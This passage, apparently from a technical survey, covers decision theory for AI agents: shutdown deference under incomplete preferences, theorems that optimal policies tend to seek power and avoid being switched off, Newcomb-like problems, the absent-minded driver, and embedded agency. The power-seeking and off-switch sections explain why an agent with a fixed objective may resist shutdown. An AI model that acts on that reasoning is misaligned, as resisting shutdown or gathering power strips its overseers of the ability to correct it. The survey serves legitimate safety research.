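### When the human can't rank the options

The informed human in this game can compare any two outcomes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argued in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025) that this assumption can undermine the result. Suppose the human cares about speed and privacy and can't trade one off against the other. Plan X scores 3 for speed and 1 for privacy, and plan Y scores 1 for speed and 3 for privacy. If a questionnaire forces a choice, the human may give more weight to speed one day and choose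 X, then give more weight to privacy another day and choose Y.

A robot that assumes a single utility function interprets these reversals as errors. If it also has no uncertainty about that function, it never defers, because it expects an error-prone human only to make things worse. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose letting people answer that two options are incomparable and having the robot learn several utility functions. If the human is rational, no other action is then better than deferring on every function.

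The argument is strongest against robots that learn a single best estimate. In 1,000 simulations with noisy preference data, such a robot never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty often did. Forced choices therefore weaken the case for deferring but do not always defeat it. The guarantee with incomplete preferences is also weaker than the original one, since other actions may be undominated too.

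For shutdown commands, Benavoli and colleagues propose giving obedience strict priority over the task, by making obedience the first number in a lexicographic utility and the task the second. A fixed bonus for obedience would fail once the robot had enough tasks to outweigh it. But strict priority has the drawback described earlier, because even a tiny effect on the robot's chance of obeying a later command would outweigh the task. Benavoli and colleagues reply that a shutdown command is clear enough to avoid most such uncertainty.

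### Optimal policies and open options

A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can rarely achieve the objective once it is off. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this informal argument into theorems about MDPs. They define the power of a state as the agent's average success there over many possible reward functions:

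$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can't change, and the factor in front converts the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A junction leading to three dead ends has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three such numbers.

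Suppose an agent can go left and be switched off for good, or go right to this junction, and cares only about its long-run average reward. Going left is optimal if "off" has the highest reward of the four final states. Swapping that reward with the reward of any of the other three states makes going right optimal, so right is optimal for three quarters of the ways to assign any four different rewards to these states. Turner and colleagues prove that similar symmetries make it optimal, for most reward functions, to keep a range of options open. In this example, going right loses its advantage at γ = 0, because the agent then compares only the next two states.

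A result that holds for most reward functions doesn't predict what a particular agent will do, because designers don't choose rewards at random. For example, a reward given only for being off makes going left optimal. The theorems also concern optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave it to later work to extend them to the policies that training produces. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), takes a step toward this by extending the comparison of power to nearly optimal policies.

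### Power without a reward function

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) drops the discounted rewards and studies finite decision trees with any utility function over final outcomes. A position's power depends on which lotteries the agent can still bring about from it. Tarsney generates the agent's utility function at random, using a process that favours no outcome over another, rules out no range of utilities and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything. The table shows how often this agent chooses the more powerful of two positions, under four definitions of "more powerful".

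| The more powerful position's set of lotteries | How often the agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| contains the other set and more | more than half the time |
| contains the other set, with room to spare in every direction | almost always |
| contains a copy of the other set with the outcomes relabelled, and more | at least half the time |
| contains such a copy, with room to spare in every direction | more than half the time |

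These results give some support to the claim that survival, information and general-purpose resources are useful for most goals. For example, an agent that survives can usually still do nothing, so it can choose the same lottery over outcomes that its death would produce, or choose a different one.

But many positions can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect (utility 1) and one terrible (utility 0) has an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome has an expected utility of 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Which position a random agent is more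 likely to choose depends on how common each type of agent is, so Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking by power can predict its choices.

The predictions are strongest for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every expected-utility maximiser would want this power unless its prospects were very good without it, or the attempt would use too many resources or be too risky. The results support much weaker predictions in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is dangerous and closes off other options.

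Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones, and training might give such systems goals that make them avoid power. Power in this sense also doesn't always come at someone else's expense. For example, several friends ordering a pizza each have absolute power over the toppings if they would all accept anyone's suggestion.

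## When the outcome depends on the agent's policy or its memory

All the agent designs above choose actions by comparing their consequences. An MDP lists those consequences in a table with one row for each pair of state and action. The table leaves out the possibility that other people or programs may respond to the agent's policy, because they have studied it or can predict it, and the possibility that the agent may forget which state it is in.

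### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle that he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A player can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. Before the player chooses, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicts that the player will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. Suppose its prediction is correct for 99% of the players who take only the opaque box and 99% of those who take both.

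| Choice | Payoff if the million is there | Payoff if the opaque box is empty | Expected value given the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 | 990,000 |
| both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |

The last column favours taking one box. But the contents can no longer change, and whatever they are, both boxes together hold 1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

*Evidential decision theory* follows the last column, and *causal decision theory* follows the comparison within each of the other two. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, show that the formulas differ in a single term. If $s$ is the hidden state (here the contents of the opaque box), $a$ the action and $e$ the result, the two theories use

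$$P(e \mid a) = \sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s \mid a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(e \mid \text{do}(a)) = \sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s).$$

An evidential player treats the choice as evidence about what is in the box, but a causal player gives the million the same probability whichever choice is made, because choosing can't change what is already inside. If that probability is 0.5, taking one box is worth 500,000 and taking both is worth 501,000. Taking both is worth 1,000 more at any other probability too.

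The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this good, since an evidential player takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Everitt and colleagues therefore think that problems of this kind are fairly common. For example, employers try to predict whether employees are trustworthy, and someone with access to an AI system's source code could predict the system's behavior much more accurately.

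People who take one box point out that they usually leave much richer. People who take both reply that the predictor is rewarding a bad choice, and that a friend who could see into the opaque box would always advise taking both. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, 31.4% favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one.

In other cases, evidential reasoning looks worse. Suppose a parasite makes people ill and also makes them fond of cats. One person in ten has it, and 80% of carriers but only 20% of other people would pet a kitten. Petting is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10. Someone who pets the kitten has a 31% chance of being a carrier, compared with 3% for someone who doesn't. The expected value is −2.1 for petting and −0.3 for refraining, so an evidential reasoner doesn't pet the kitten, although petting it can't cause an infection. Defenders of the theory often reply that people can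 already feel their fondness for cats, so they learn nothing new from petting the kitten.

### Choosing the transition model

An MDP needs one probability for each result of each action, so the modeller has to settle this dispute before solving it. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about Savage's theory. In Newcomb's problem, the modeller can set the probability of the million to 0.99 for taking one box and 0.01 for taking both, or use the same probability for either choice. Bellman's equation then gives the evidential answer with the first pair of probabilities and the causal answer with the second.

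A POMDP usually gives the causal answer because the contents of the box are part of the hidden state, and the player's belief about the current state does not depend on which action the player takes next.

The better choice can also depend on how the analyst estimates the table. Averaging the winnings of past players gives 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. If the analyst instead assigns the choice by coin flip after the predictor has filled the boxes, taking both yields 1,000 more on average. The two methods agree for the ageing machine, because nothing outside the state influences both the owner's choice and the wear.

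Everitt and colleagues show that evidential decision theory has two versions when an agent makes several decisions, because the agent can treat either its next action or its whole future policy as evidence. Suppose a predictor pays out a million today if it expects the agent to turn down an extra 1,000 tomorrow. Before learning whether it will be paid, the agent can sell its claim to today's payment for 300,000. It knows that it will accept the 1,000 tomorrow, because refusing by then would gain it nothing. An agent that uses only today's action as evidence, and whose model gives even odds on tomorrow's choice, values the claim at 500,000 and keeps it. An agent that uses its whole policy as evidence values the claim at 10,000 and sells it.

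### Learning when the environment knows the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) extends the MDP so that transitions and rewards can depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. The main example is a self-driving car. If the car drove carefully on some days and aggressively on others, without other drivers knowing which, a trial might favour careful driving. But once other drivers know that such cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them, which makes careful trips slower.

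In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability $p$ that the agent will take one box, and puts 10 in the opaque box with that probability. The transparent box holds 5. One box is therefore worth $10p$ and both are worth $10p + 5$, so the policy earns

$$p \times 10p + (1-p)(10p+5) = 5 + 5p.$$

The best policy always takes one box and earns 10. But under every policy, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one. The best policy therefore doesn't satisfy Bellman's optimality equation, because its value is 10 while the highest value of any action under it is 15.

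Q-learning and other *value-based* methods shift towards the action with the highest estimated value. A learner that takes one box and occasionally tries both will find that taking both earns more, so it switches to taking both, and its reward falls to 5. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and it increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate, it can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one whose every action is a best response when the environment is responding to that policy. Always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy here. A learner that stops exploring may stay with one box, because it no longer learns what taking both would earn.

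The result depends on what the predictor predicts. If it predicts each action, including the learner's random experiments, with fixed accuracy, the problem is an ordinary MDP. Q-learning then learns to take one box.

A ratifiable policy always exists when rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may never settle on one. In one example, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. A traveller who chooses Damascus with probability $p$ earns $20p(1-p)$ on average, which is highest at $p$ = 0.5, the only ratifiable policy. A learner that takes the action it rates best, except for rare experiments, never gives the two cities equal probability. Death is then more likely to go to whichever city the learner favours, so the learner keeps switching.

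Learners that randomise according to their estimated values can do better. When Bell and colleagues changed the payoff for meeting Death in Aleppo from 0 to 5, the best policy was to choose Aleppo two thirds of the time, and such learners reliably reached it if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But they also constructed a three-action problem in which these learners almost surely never settle on a policy.

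Rewards can also come from an overseer who judges the agent's choices. Oesterheld (2019) points out that there are then two decision theories, the agent's and the overseer's. In Newcomb's problem, if the overseer uses causal decision theory and scores each choice before anyone opens the box, taking both boxes gets the higher score.

In principle, a planner can avoid the learners' mistake by assigning values to whole policies instead of actions. But thirty states with two actions each give about a billion deterministic policies, and the planner can no longer use Bellman's equation to compare actions state by state. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents a program for Newcomb-like problems with only one state. Like a robust planner, the program ranks its options by the lowest expected reward that its beliefs allow for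 each.

### The absent-minded driver

In Newcomb's problem, someone else predicts the player's choice. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives an example in which a driver's forgetfulness links two choices. The driver leaves a bar and gets home by taking the second exit, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver can't remember whether they have already passed one.

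The pig breeder without records also violated the no-forgetting assumption, but always knew which month it was. The driver has to follow the same rule at both exits. If the driver continues with probability $p$ at each, the trip is worth

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. In an MDP, randomising never improves on the best deterministic policy. Piccione and Rubinstein show that it helps here only because the driver may face the same decision twice without knowing it.

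Now suppose the driver follows this plan and comes to an exit. In 900 such trips, the driver reaches the first exit 900 times and the second 600 times, so the probability that this is the first is 0.6. If the driver can choose a new probability $p$ for this exit and any later one, the expected payoff is

$$0.6\,(4p - 3p^2) + 0.4\,(4 - 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p - 1.8p^2.$$

This expected payoff is highest, at 1.8, when $p$ = 1/3, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. The driver now wants to change the plan, although nothing unexpected has happened. But a driver who continued with probability 1/3 from the start would average only 1 per trip.

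The revision is based on a 40% chance that the driver has already passed the first exit, which is correct only under the old plan. Under the new plan the chance would be 25%, and the driver would want to revise again, to continuing with probability 1/2. The only plan the driver would not want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that the driver can decide only what to do at the present exit. Suppose the driver continues with probability $q$ at the other one. The probability that this is the first exit is then $1/(1+q)$, and the two actions are worth

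$$\text{continue: } \frac{4-2q}{1+q} \qquad\qquad \text{exit: } \frac{4q}{1+q}.$$

At $q$ = 2/3, exiting and continuing are both worth 1.6, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. This is the only such probability, because the driver would always continue at any lower $q$ and always exit at any higher one. Aumann and colleagues note in *The Forgetful Passenger* that the best plan passes this test in general. In other problems, a worse plan can also pass, such as the one in which two people both go to the worse café.

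In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein question why a driver who changes his mind at one exit should believe that this is no evidence about what he does at the other, where the circumstances are identical. They also respond to Gilboa (1997), who argues in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* that a correct model never puts two decisions on the same route in one information set. Gilboa treats the driver as two agents, either of whom may act first. But this game has an extra solution, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues, and its average payoff of 2 is more than a single absent-minded driver can achieve.

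Piccione and Rubinstein nevertheless accept that the driver should follow the best initial plan. The dispute is about which reasoning at the exit supports it. A designer programming a robot that has no memory can avoid the dispute by choosing $p$ before the trip and judging it by the average payoff per trip. Averaging over exits gives a different figure because trips that reach both exits count twice. Of the 900 trips, 300 end at the first exit, 200 at home and 400 at the motel. Their payoffs total 1,200, or 4/3 per trip. Counting each trip's payoff once for every exit it reaches gives 2,400 over 1,500 exits, or 1.6 per exit.

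Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* classes the driver's problem as Newcomb-like, with the two decisions linked only by poor memory. Aumann and colleagues' calculation is causal, since it holds the choice at the other exit fixed. Holding the prediction fixed leads players to the worse outcome in Newcomb's problem, but the same approach supports the best plan here.

### A planner that is part of its world

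The robot's designer can compare programs from outside the robot's world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, criticise theories such as AIXI for giving the agent this outside position too. A real agent is smaller than its environment and made of the same material. A complete model of the world would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself, so the agent can't store one. Its hypotheses therefore don't include the true world, and many guarantees for Bayesian learning no longer apply.

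An agent that knows its own program also has trouble evaluating actions it won't take. Suppose it can take $5 or $10 and is certain that it will take the $10. The expected result of taking the $5 is then conditional on an event with probability zero, so calculating it gives 0/0, which is undefined.

Using logic instead of probabilities can lead to a worse mistake. Suppose the program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, and otherwise takes the $10. Consider the statement with $x$ = 5 and $y$ = 0:

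1. If a proof of this statement exists, a long enough search finds it, and the program takes the $5.
2. The statement is then true. Taking the $5 does bring $5, and the second half is true because the program doesn't take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. The program can therefore prove that a proof of the statement would make it true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, anything with this property is provable. The proof exists, so the program finds it and takes the $5.

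Adding some uncertainty about the agent's own actions prevents the division by zero, but it doesn't guarantee sensible expectations. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent believes that it would take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, so it expects disaster on that path and always goes left. Random experiments can also mislead an agent about the results of a policy. A security guard who steals once at random may go unpunished, but nobody would hire a guard with a policy of stealing.

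### Partial answers

Under *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it observed anything. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states a probability $p$ that it is high. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. Showing a low card reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer the high ones, and she loses an average of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses only 25 cents. An updateless Alice therefore hides even a low card. The theory also does well in Newcomb's problem, but the agent must be able to foresee every possibility at the start, which an agent smaller than its world can't do.

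Other proposals put the agent into its own model. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its percepts. They prove that it still fails in some of the ways critics had described. One cause is that none of the programs it uses as hypotheses can reproduce its behaviour.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this obstacle with a predictor that can consistently predict worlds containing agents that use the same predictor. The predictor avoids contradictions by randomising, like the 2015 *reflective oracles* it builds on. The paper's agents consider whole universes that include themselves, and choose evidentially, treating their own actions as evidence about the universe they are in.

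This changes what they do when they meet a copy of themselves. Suppose two copies each receive 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 4 and the other copy receives nothing. Defecting yields more whatever the other does, so a causal agent defects, as does its copy, and each receives 1. The embedded agent treats its own cooperation as evidence that its copy will cooperate, and receives 3. It doesn't need to see the other agent's code, because its prior, like AIXI's, favours short descriptions. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, while describing two copies takes slightly more than 1,000.

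Some of Demski and Garrabrant's problems remain. These agents are uncomputable, and their predictions of one another are consistent only if they all consult the same oracle. The agent must give every action a nonzero probability, and the paper proves that this doesn't prevent the cosmic-ray mistake. As with AIXI, a dogmatic prior can make the agent follow any deterministic policy, in this case by making every departure from it look like evidence of a bad world. The paper leaves open how an agent could safely rewrite its own decision procedure or goals.
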